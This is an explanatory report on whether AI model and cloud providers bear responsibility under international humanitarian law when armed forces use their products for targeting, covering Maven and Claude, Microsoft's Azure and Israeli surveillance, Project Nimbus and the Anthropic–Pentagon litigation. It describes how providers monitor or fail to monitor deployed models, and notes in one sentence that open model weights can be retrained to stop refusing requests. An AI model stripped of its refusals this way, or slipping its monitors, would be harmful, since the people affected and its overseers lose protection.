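# Accountability of AI model and cloud providers under international humanitarian law for military use of their products

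## How a general-purpose model reaches a targeting decision, and which law applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how armed forces fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Its main sources are treaties, above all the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, and customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. The diplomats who wrote those treaties had governments, commanders and soldiers in mind. Some armed forces now use commercial AI models and rented cloud computing to find and choose targets, which involves technology companies more closely in those decisions. When such an attack breaks the law, the armed force and its officers are the obvious parties to hold responsible. It is far less settled whether the supplier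 is also responsible, and under which law.

A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is an AI model trained for many tasks. The best known are large language models, which take in and produce text. The same model can draft a bank's letters and summarise intercepted phone calls, so its maker may know little about how any one customer uses it. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) warned that commercial models were moving into surveillance and targeting while policymakers worried mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also noted that Gospel and Lavender, two targeting systems that Israel has used in Gaza, are not foundation models. This matters for blame because whoever builds software to nominate targets knows what it is for.

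By 2026 a general-purpose model was part of the US military's targeting process. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform that helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic.

### From the trained model to the strike

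Suppose an analyst in a headquarters asks a targeting platform which buildings in a town an enemy artillery brigade is using. Several companies will have shaped the answer.

The model provider chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse some requests, tests it and writes a usage policy that customers must accept. Until delivery, the provider can inspect and change almost everything about the model. After that, what it can see and change depends largely on where the model runs. On Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, safeguards can detect harmful requests in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025, the model refused some prompts from a US public-health agency that was using this version.

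Most of this does not apply on the military's own systems. The fullest public account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon barred it as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The model stays fixed until a newly trained one replaces it. Anthropic's usage policy, which was a contract term, forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

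The provider can still influence military use, though more slowly, by changing the design of the next version or refusing to supply one. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, ruling on a separate designation of Anthropic, accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The district court had found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. The judges disagreed more about trust than about technology, as influence over a model still in training is a different power from access to a deployed model. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Preserving Decision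 Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the military's broader concern that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what an armed force can do in practice.

The cloud company is also a provider. It runs the computers that hold the model, the military's data and the software that connects them. It can measure how much computing a customer uses, and it can ordinarily close an account. Whether it can read the customer's data depends on who holds the encryption keys, who staffs the site and what the contract allows. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and its cloud suppliers test the model's security and its answers to prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests, so the Pentagon may know more than Anthropic about how the model behaves on military tasks.

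The next party is the integrator, the company that builds the provider's model into a military system. Palantir, a US data company, does this for Maven, which drew on 179 data sources in one US command's deployment in 2024. In a typical design, the integrator's software takes the analyst's question, searches the available sources, and sends the model the matching records, standing instructions and the question. It then turns the reply into a paragraph, a ranked list or a marker on a map. The integrator therefore controls what the model receives. It can also reword the instructions, change the ranking or switch to another company's model without retraining anything.

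A language model seldom works alone in a targeting system. Separate computer-vision models label vehicles and buildings in satellite and drone footage. According to a former technology chief of the Maven programme cited by CSIS, language models can take in thousands of these detections and look for patterns over time. A mistake in the final list may come from a vision model, an out-of-date record, the search step or the language model, and each may have a different supplier.

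The analyst sees the model's answer and can usually open the footage and records behind it, but cannot inspect why the model put one building above another. People remain responsible for checking the labels. In a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which leaves few people to check each target. CSIS, which reports these figures, reads them generously when it concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, among the common objections to these tools.

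A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and decides whether to attack. In Maven, all of this can happen on one screen. If the attack is ordered, a crew or launcher receives the target and carries out the strike. When the model runs on a classified network, its provider learns of the strike only if the military chooses to disclose it or the news reports it.

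### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The software in this chain is a decision-support system. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines this as a tool that informs a person's choice of target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas a decision-support system's mistake kills only if someone acts on it. That person is the first candidate for legal responsibility.

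The border between suggesting targets and selecting them is harder to maintain than to define. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of software agents that search intelligence feeds and offer commanders target options within seconds. The Pentagon states that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) also reports that a defence intelligence official outside the programme expects it will be nearly impossible to govern all the agents now spreading through the department.

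An officer who takes only seconds to approve a target that software proposed in seconds is still legally the one who decided. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) holds that commanders must always verify targets and weigh civilian harm, whatever tool they use. It adds that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and moved into targeting because its operators experimented with it. A product can thus come to be used for targeting in a way its supplier never planned, which complicates the question of whether such software is a "means of warfare" that states must review, discussed in a later section.

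### What the law demands of an attack

The Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses" in its contract talks with Anthropic. Whether an attack is lawful depends mainly on three rules in Additional Protocol I. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined that treaty, but the rules are also customary law and so, as SIPRI notes, bind all parties to armed conflicts.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives, such as a barracks, and not against civilians or civilian objects, such as a school. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The principle also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as firing a rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a town.

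Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying an apartment block full of civilians to kill one sentry on its roof would be disproportionate. The law sets no formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, so officers and judges have to weigh them case by case.

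The rules on precautions govern how an attacker reaches a targeting decision. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. If the latest image of a building is ten years old and a drone could photograph it that afternoon, the planner should send the drone.

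All three rules judge an attack by what the attacker knew or should have found out beforehand, and the death toll afterwards is only evidence. The quality of a machine's summary therefore matters legally, and SIPRI describes two ways a biased system does damage. First, it may misidentify people. If its training data associated fighters with groups of young men carrying guns, it may flag a hunting party, and an officer who trusts the flag breaks the rule of distinction or the duty to verify. Second, it may miss people who are there. A system that uses phone activity as a sign of civilian presence will undercount a poor district with few phones, so the estimate of civilian harm used in the proportionality judgement will be too low.

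### When an unlawful attack is a war crime

A war crime is a serious violation of IHL for which an individual bears criminal responsibility. Most violations are not war crimes, and the state answers for them by stopping, making reparation and disciplining its forces. The list of war crimes that lawyers use most is Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court. The two crimes that matter most for targeting are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and, in a war between states, launching an attack in the knowledge that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive". The ordinary proportionality rule does not include the word "clearly", so a strike can be unlawful without being criminal. The Statute contains no offence of merely failing to take precautions.

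If a strike on the building at the top of the analyst's list kills eight residents, its legality depends on what the commander knew and intended, and on what the officers checked beforehand. If several sources placed the brigade's command post on the ground floor, and the commander expected about that many deaths, chose a small warhead and judged the harm proportionate to disabling the brigade, the attack was probably lawful. If the command post had moved out a year earlier but the officers honestly believed it was still there, the strike was an error that breaches IHL only if they skipped a check they could have made. Even then, it is unlikely to be a war crime under the Rome Statute, because nobody meant to hit civilians. If the commander knew the post had gone and ordered the strike to terrorise the neighbourhood, it is a war crime.

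The strike on a girls' school in Iran in 2026 shows how hard it is to classify real cases. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to an adjacent military base, that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Verification is meant to catch changes like a fence that had stood for a decade, so there is a strong case that the attackers breached the duty of precautions. Nothing in the finding suggests that anyone knew the building was a school. If it holds, the strike was a grave violation but probably not a war crime under the Rome Statute.

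Under criminal law, a supplier's liability for helping someone depends first on whether that person committed a crime. If officers make an honest mistake by relying on a model's false summary, the provider has no war crime to be an accomplice to, however bad the model was. A prosecutor need not have convicted the officer, but must prove that the crime took place.

The hard cases lie between mistake and intent. A unit might learn from months of use that one target nomination in eight is wrong, yet keep approving them after a glance. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attacker who is reckless about whether the victims are civilians can be guilty of attacking them. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise, and the International Criminal Court's judges have generally interpreted that test as excluding recklessness. Whether routine reliance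 on a list that its users know to be faulty can be a war crime, and so whether the list's supplier can be an accomplice, depends a good deal on which court hears the case.

### Three questions about the provider

Suppose a newspaper reports that a commercial model wrote the analyst's summary, and a campaigner says the model's maker has violated the Geneva Conventions. The accusation could mean three things, and people arguing about it in public tend to shift between them.

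Accountability could mean that IHL itself binds the company. The rules on attacks address the parties to a conflict, and a firm that sells software to one side is not normally a party. Individuals can still be liable, since a civilian can commit a war crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* explain that technology companies and their staff are initially protected as civilians, but that a company's infrastructure can become a lawful target if one side uses it to make an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers the other side a definite advantage. A data centre can lose its protection in this way even if its owner has broken no rule, so being a lawful target does not mean that the company is guilty of a violation.

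The campaigner may instead mean that the company, or someone who works there, is liable for the commander's violation. This liability is pursued through aiding and abetting charges and lawsuits in national courts. It requires a violation by somebody else, a contribution to it and, in criminal cases, a guilty state of mind. Each party's view of how the model is used can be evidence of what it knew. A provider that cannot read its customer's prompts can plausibly deny knowing about a particular strike, but it is harder for it to deny knowing what sort of customer it has, particularly once investigators and journalists have publicly described that customer's conduct.

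Or the complaint may be that the company did not meet non-binding standards. The ICRC encourages technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products, to avoid contributing to violations and to reduce the risks to civilians. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) call for similar checks by every business. These expectations apply before any strike and whether or not a crime occurs, but a company that ignores them may face only criticism or the loss of an investor. In the case of the outdated command post, the provider could fall outside the rules on attacks and not be an accomplice to a crime, but still have sold its model without making checks that it plainly should have made.

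## What providers have supplied, and what they can know and control

Most public evidence about commercial AI and cloud services in war comes from leaks, court filings and the companies' own statements. Journalists and judges have looked most closely at four cases: Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, the Nimbus cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government, the use of Anthropic's Claude in the US war on Iran, and Claude's reported use in the raid that captured Venezuela's president. No company has publicly confirmed that its product helped to pick a particular target in any of these cases.

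### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rents out storage, computing power and ready-made AI models, and Israel's defence ministry is a customer. Microsoft (2025) lists its sales to the ministry as software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as language translation. The Associated Press had reported in February 2025, citing internal company data, that in March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI models at nearly 200 times the rate of the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. OpenAI told the agency that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. Both statements can be true because Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through Azure, so an army can use them without a contract with OpenAI.

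In May 2025, after complaints from employees, Microsoft published the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of staff, read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft conceded that this finding has large gaps, because it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what happens on the Israeli defense ministry's government cloud, which other providers run.

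Microsoft also disclosed that it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after 7 October, approving some requests and denying others. During those weeks its staff knew something of what the government wanted to do and decided request by request, which does not happen under an ordinary cloud subscription.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence corps, was running a surveillance system on Azure. According to Amnesty International's summary, the system collected, stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources from the unit told the reporters that officers had used the stored calls to prepare air strikes. Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data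 the unit kept on its servers. Nine days after the report, it announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave staff the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the customer's files. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then switched off specified subscriptions, citing the ban on mass surveillance of civilians in its terms. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing.

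The first review had also drawn on staff and documents, and the Dutch storage presumably appeared in Microsoft's accounts in May as it did in September, but the second team had a precise allegation to check. A cloud company's billing records show how much a customer stores and where. A large, sudden purchase by an intelligence unit is at least a reason to ask questions, but the records do not show that the files are recorded phone calls.

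Smith described evidence about storage and AI services and did not mention air strikes, so the claim that the recordings helped officers prepare strikes still rests on the reporters' anonymous sources. Microsoft has not formally corrected its May finding that it had no evidence of targeting, though that finding now looks much weaker.

Switching off the service may have had little effect on the unit. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* carries an extract from the Guardian in which sources said that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. The unit appears to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplies other products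 to the ministry, and campaigners have since sent Microsoft legal notices, which a later section covers.

### Project Nimbus

The government cloud that Microsoft could not see is almost certainly Project Nimbus. In 2021 Google and Amazon won the contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to move Israeli government bodies onto cloud servers in Israel. The finance ministry said at the time that the project would serve the defence establishment as well as civilian ministries.

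Critics of Nimbus have focused on the rights Google and Amazon gave up in the contract. A finance ministry lawyer told Israeli reporters in 2021 that its terms bar the companies from shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported, based on leaked documents, that the companies are not allowed to suspend Israel's access even if its use breaks their standard terms of service, and that a company that did so would face financial penalties and a claim for breach of contract.

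The same reporters described an arrangement for the companies to tip off Israel if a foreign court secretly ordered them to hand over Israeli data. The company that received the order would pay Israel a small sum that matched the foreign country's telephone code. Google and Amazon both denied evading their legal obligations, and the Israeli finance ministry rejected as baseless the suggestion that it makes companies break the law.

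Google has long described the contract differently, maintaining that Nimbus serves ministries that agree to its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the work is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Time magazine reported in April 2024, citing a draft contract, that the defence ministry had its own secure entry point into Google Cloud. That weakens Google's statement but doesn't quite contradict it, because a defence ministry also does work unrelated to weapons or intelligence, such as running payrolls and hospitals. The Intercept reported in May 2025 that a confidential Google assessment, written before the company signed the contract, had warned that Google would be able to see very little of what Israel did with the service.

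The most specific allegation about Amazon comes from an August 2024 report in +972 Magazine. Military sources told the magazine that Israeli intelligence stored surveillance data on Amazon's servers and that, on rare occasions, this had helped officers confirm targets for air strikes. Amazon has not confirmed the allegation, and nobody has published a document that ties a Nimbus service to a specific strike.

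If the leaked terms are accurate, Google and Amazon could close an account as easily as Microsoft did, but have promised not to. They would also have difficulty learning of an abuse, and would face heavy penalties for acting on it.

### Claude in the war on Iran

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. The war on Iran began the next day, while Anthropic was still supplying the Claude model that ran inside Maven Smart System, the Palantir targeting platform that the CSIS explainer describes.

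Claude's use in Maven is well documented, but its role in any given strike is not, since an officer can add a building to the target list without using Claude. The figure of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours covers the output of the whole system and its staff.

This gap in the evidence is most serious for the strike on the girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that about 120 children were killed. US officials cited in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These explanations implicate different parties. If the target database still listed the building as part of the neighbouring base, a language model that summarised the entry accurately would have repeated the error without adding to it. If the model left a warning out of its summary, or presented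 an old record as current, the model or the integrator's software around it introduced a new error. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

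It is credible that Amodei does not know, because Anthropic cannot read the prompts that officers send to Claude Gov, the Pentagon's separate version of the model. A log of what officers asked about that building and what the model replied would settle the question, if one survives. The Pentagon, and perhaps its contractors, would hold it.

Even if Anthropic had known, it might have had no grounds for complaint under its own policy. It fought to prohibit two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve is neither.

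### The Venezuela raid

US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation, through the company's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic would not comment on whether Claude had been used in any specific operation, but said that every use had to comply with its policies. No public account establishes what the model did. It might have translated intercepted calls, sorted documents or helped to plan the assault.

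The Pentagon began using Claude in operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The raid later became evidence in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. It also put into the court record press reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the Maduro operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

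The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the episode amounted to much less than the Pentagon had suggested. The record did not show whether the executive was asking about the model's reliability, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

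The most plausible reading of these accounts is that someone at Anthropic heard of the use after the fact and asked a business partner about it. The company's own systems had not alerted it to the use, and its question had no effect on military operations. Asking damaged its relations with the customer, so other providers may well hesitate to ask similar questions.

### How a provider learns of a use

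A provider's ability to learn how its product is used, and to act on what it learns, depends mainly on whose computers the product runs on. The findings about Claude by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and the statements about Azure by Microsoft and Smith, are specific enough to allow a comparison of the arrangements.

| Where the product runs | What the provider can see | How the provider can intervene |
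|---|---|---|
| The provider's own commercial AI service | Requests, which automated safeguards can check as they arrive | Block a request or close the account |
| A cloud account that the customer rents | Amount, type and location of the services used; contents stay closed under privacy commitments | Switch off subscriptions |
| A classified network, supplied through a contractor | Nothing directly; only what the customer or contractor passes on | Train the next version differently or stop supplying |
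| The customer's own servers | The sale, and any request for support | Withhold support and updates |

Logging does not remove these differences. A log that the provider cannot open, such as Claude Gov's risk scores, may help an investigator years later, but the provider learns nothing from it at the time.

Providers often learn more about how a military uses their products from their own staff than from their software, because an engineer who spends weeks fixing a unit's storage will usually learn what the storage is for. The Guardian and its partners reported in January 2025, based on leaked documents, that the Israeli defence ministry had bought about 19,000 hours of engineering and consulting help from Microsoft during the first months of the Gaza war.

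The people who decide on contracts may not have that knowledge. According to The Intercept's account of the Nimbus assessment, a team of Israeli employees with security clearances would receive information they could not share with the rest of Google. An executive can therefore be unaware of what some of the company's staff know.

Providers learn most of the rest from outsiders. In the Microsoft case, the company got the decisive information from a newspaper, whose sources worked with the system. A provider that waits for such reports will learn only of uses that someone chose to leak, usually long after those uses began.

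A provider could also require the customer to ask before particular uses. Michael stated that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their two prohibitions if the Pentagon called the company in real time for each one. The Pentagon regarded this as intolerable. The offer is the only basis in the record for Michael's charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. It is also the only arrangement in any of these cases under which a model provider would have learned of a particular military use before it happened.

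### Usage policies, "any lawful use" and suspension

A provider can enforce its usage policy with automated checks and account closures on a service it runs. On a classified network it has only the customer's promise to comply, and to enforce that promise it must notice a breach, prove it, and then sue or refuse to renew the contract. In some cases the Pentagon's contractors also accept the terms. Claude, for example, reached the department through the platforms of partners that agreed to Anthropic's policy.

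Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set out to end such policies. His memorandum of 9 January 2026 directed that "any lawful use" language go into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Under this clause, only the law limits how the department uses a model, whatever the company's own judgement, and the department's lawyers decide in the first instance what the law allows. A provider that suspects a violation would have to show that a particular operation was unlawful without access to the relevant facts.

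The clause has reasonable arguments behind it. Elected governments, not software vendors, answer for military operations, and an officer cannot stop during an operation to read the terms of service. Amodei accepted part of this in February 2026, when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The objection is that laws written before these tools existed may permit uses that the tools cannot yet handle safely, and a vendor is often the first to know which uses are unsafe.

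Suspending service is the bluntest remedy a provider has. Microsoft could do it because the unit's data and software were on Microsoft's machines and the contract allowed it. Google and Amazon reportedly agreed not to. Anthropic has no technical means of suspending a Claude Gov model it has already delivered, so the most it could do was decline to supply the next one. A military that fears losing its supplier in wartime has good reason to prefer this last arrangement, under which the supplier also knows least about how its product is used.

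### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before 2026, Anthropic had better relations with the US military than most AI companies. According to DW, it was the only AI firm cleared for confidential military use. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for military customers already allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

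The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei defended them in emails to Michael, mostly on practical grounds, saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows monitoring on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

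On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were an odd combination, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second as indispensable.

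Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no contractor or supplier of the US military could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

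A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems. Congress created the power out of concern over attacks on military networks through the global technology trade, and Anthropic is the first American company to receive the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Michael gave the reasons for the label in a four-page memorandum, arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, had demanded terms stricter than the law, had asked for an approval role, and had become hostile in the press. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models.

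The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, finding that the company was likely to prove that the government had punished it for its speech and denied it due process. Under the injunction, the department could still stop using Claude and move to other providers, as long as it did so lawfully (Lin, 2026).

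The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less receptive, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's access to vital AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

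The final rulings also reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment, Anthropic's right to due process and the statute, and set aside the first designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

The difference lies largely in the wording of the two laws. The older one, which Lin applied, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the appeals court considered, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority read it as making motive irrelevant. As Bot Mutiny summarised the opinion, a company that limits its model for good reasons is still limiting it. The judges accepted that Anthropic has no remote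 switch, but said that it shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

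The two courts disagree less than their results suggest, and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Providers do have the power over future versions that worried the majority. They could use it to make the next model refuse a whole category of task, but not to stop a single operation.

In its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it because the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since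 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still pending in another appeals court in October. Only one of the two designations is therefore still in force.

A defence bill that Congress was considering in July would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of one hearing.

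### What other companies have agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. Its published terms allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, with some qualifications. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added that the department would not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans.

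These cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's prohibitions, but the content of the weapons clause comes from the government's own rules. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's clause would have barred a use that the policy permits.

OpenAI relies more on its technical position. It stated that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its own safety filters, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved. If that holds in practice, OpenAI can know about and stop more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. In a leaked memorandum that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had lost the contract that day, and no outsider has tested either account.

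Google's position has changed the most. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, the programme from which today's platform grew, and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. According to The Information, the agreement states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Without a veto, Google would have roughly as much control as it reportedly has under Nimbus.

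Elon Musk's xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February 2026, before Anthropic's deadline expired. Microsoft's published terms, which apply to its customers generally, forbid using its cloud and AI to inflict harm in any way the law prohibits. Microsoft is the only company in these cases known to have cut off a military customer for breaking its rules.

Meta, by contrast, publishes the weights of its Llama models, the files of numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. Its licence prohibited military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors. A user who has the weights can run the model on an isolated network and retrain it to stop refusing requests, without further contact with Meta.

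## Whether the law of war binds companies and their staff

The treaties on the conduct of war hardly mention companies, and lawyers disagree about how IHL applies to a firm that sells AI to an army. Some hold that IHL addresses the parties to a conflict and affects a supplier only through the demands of governments and national courts. Others hold that it binds anyone whose work is closely enough linked to a war, which may include a software engineer. The two views lead to the same answer for most staff at a model or cloud company, but they can differ for the few whose work brings them close to the fighting.

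### Why the parties come first

Suppliers seldom choose targets, so a rule against attacking civilians makes most sense when it addresses the army that does. Horowitz, a lawyer at the ICRC, said in the Lawfare podcast *IHL and Private Tech in Conflict, with Jonathan Horowitz* (Lostri, Horowitz and Patja, 2024) that the warring parties are primarily responsible for compliance. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026), which is mainly about the United Kingdom, concludes that industry has no obligation to ensure that its products comply with IHL. Some scholars go further and argue that IHL addresses businesses only when they take a direct part in the fighting.

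Another reason to keep the burden on governments is that a model company cannot test whether a particular attack is proportionate. It can test whether its product summarises reports accurately, but proportionality depends on the weapon, the neighbourhood and the value of the target that day. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, accept that IHL should shape military AI from the design stage, but worry that states will rely too heavily on industry to make their systems "lawful by design". A ministry that treats a vendor's test results as proof of lawfulness is relying on the vendor for a judgement the vendor cannot make.

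Bruun and Goussac work at SIPRI, and their article is a guest post on the ICRC's blog. People sometimes cite such posts as the ICRC's own position, but the ICRC publishes its institutional views in documents issued in its own name.

### What the ICRC holds

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and assists people caught in wars. Its interpretations do not bind governments, though courts and military manuals often cite them. Its main statement on business is *Private Businesses and Armed Conflict*, a November 2024 brochure written mostly for company lawyers and compliance staff. The Australian and French Red Cross societies also worked on it.

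In the post that introduced the brochure, the ICRC and its partners wrote that IHL "directly binds all individuals whose activities are sufficiently connected to an armed conflict". These individuals can include company staff, depending on what they do. In the brochure's 2006 predecessor, the ICRC had already told companies that IHL imposes obligations on managers and employees. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, explicitly applies this principle to employees of technology companies.

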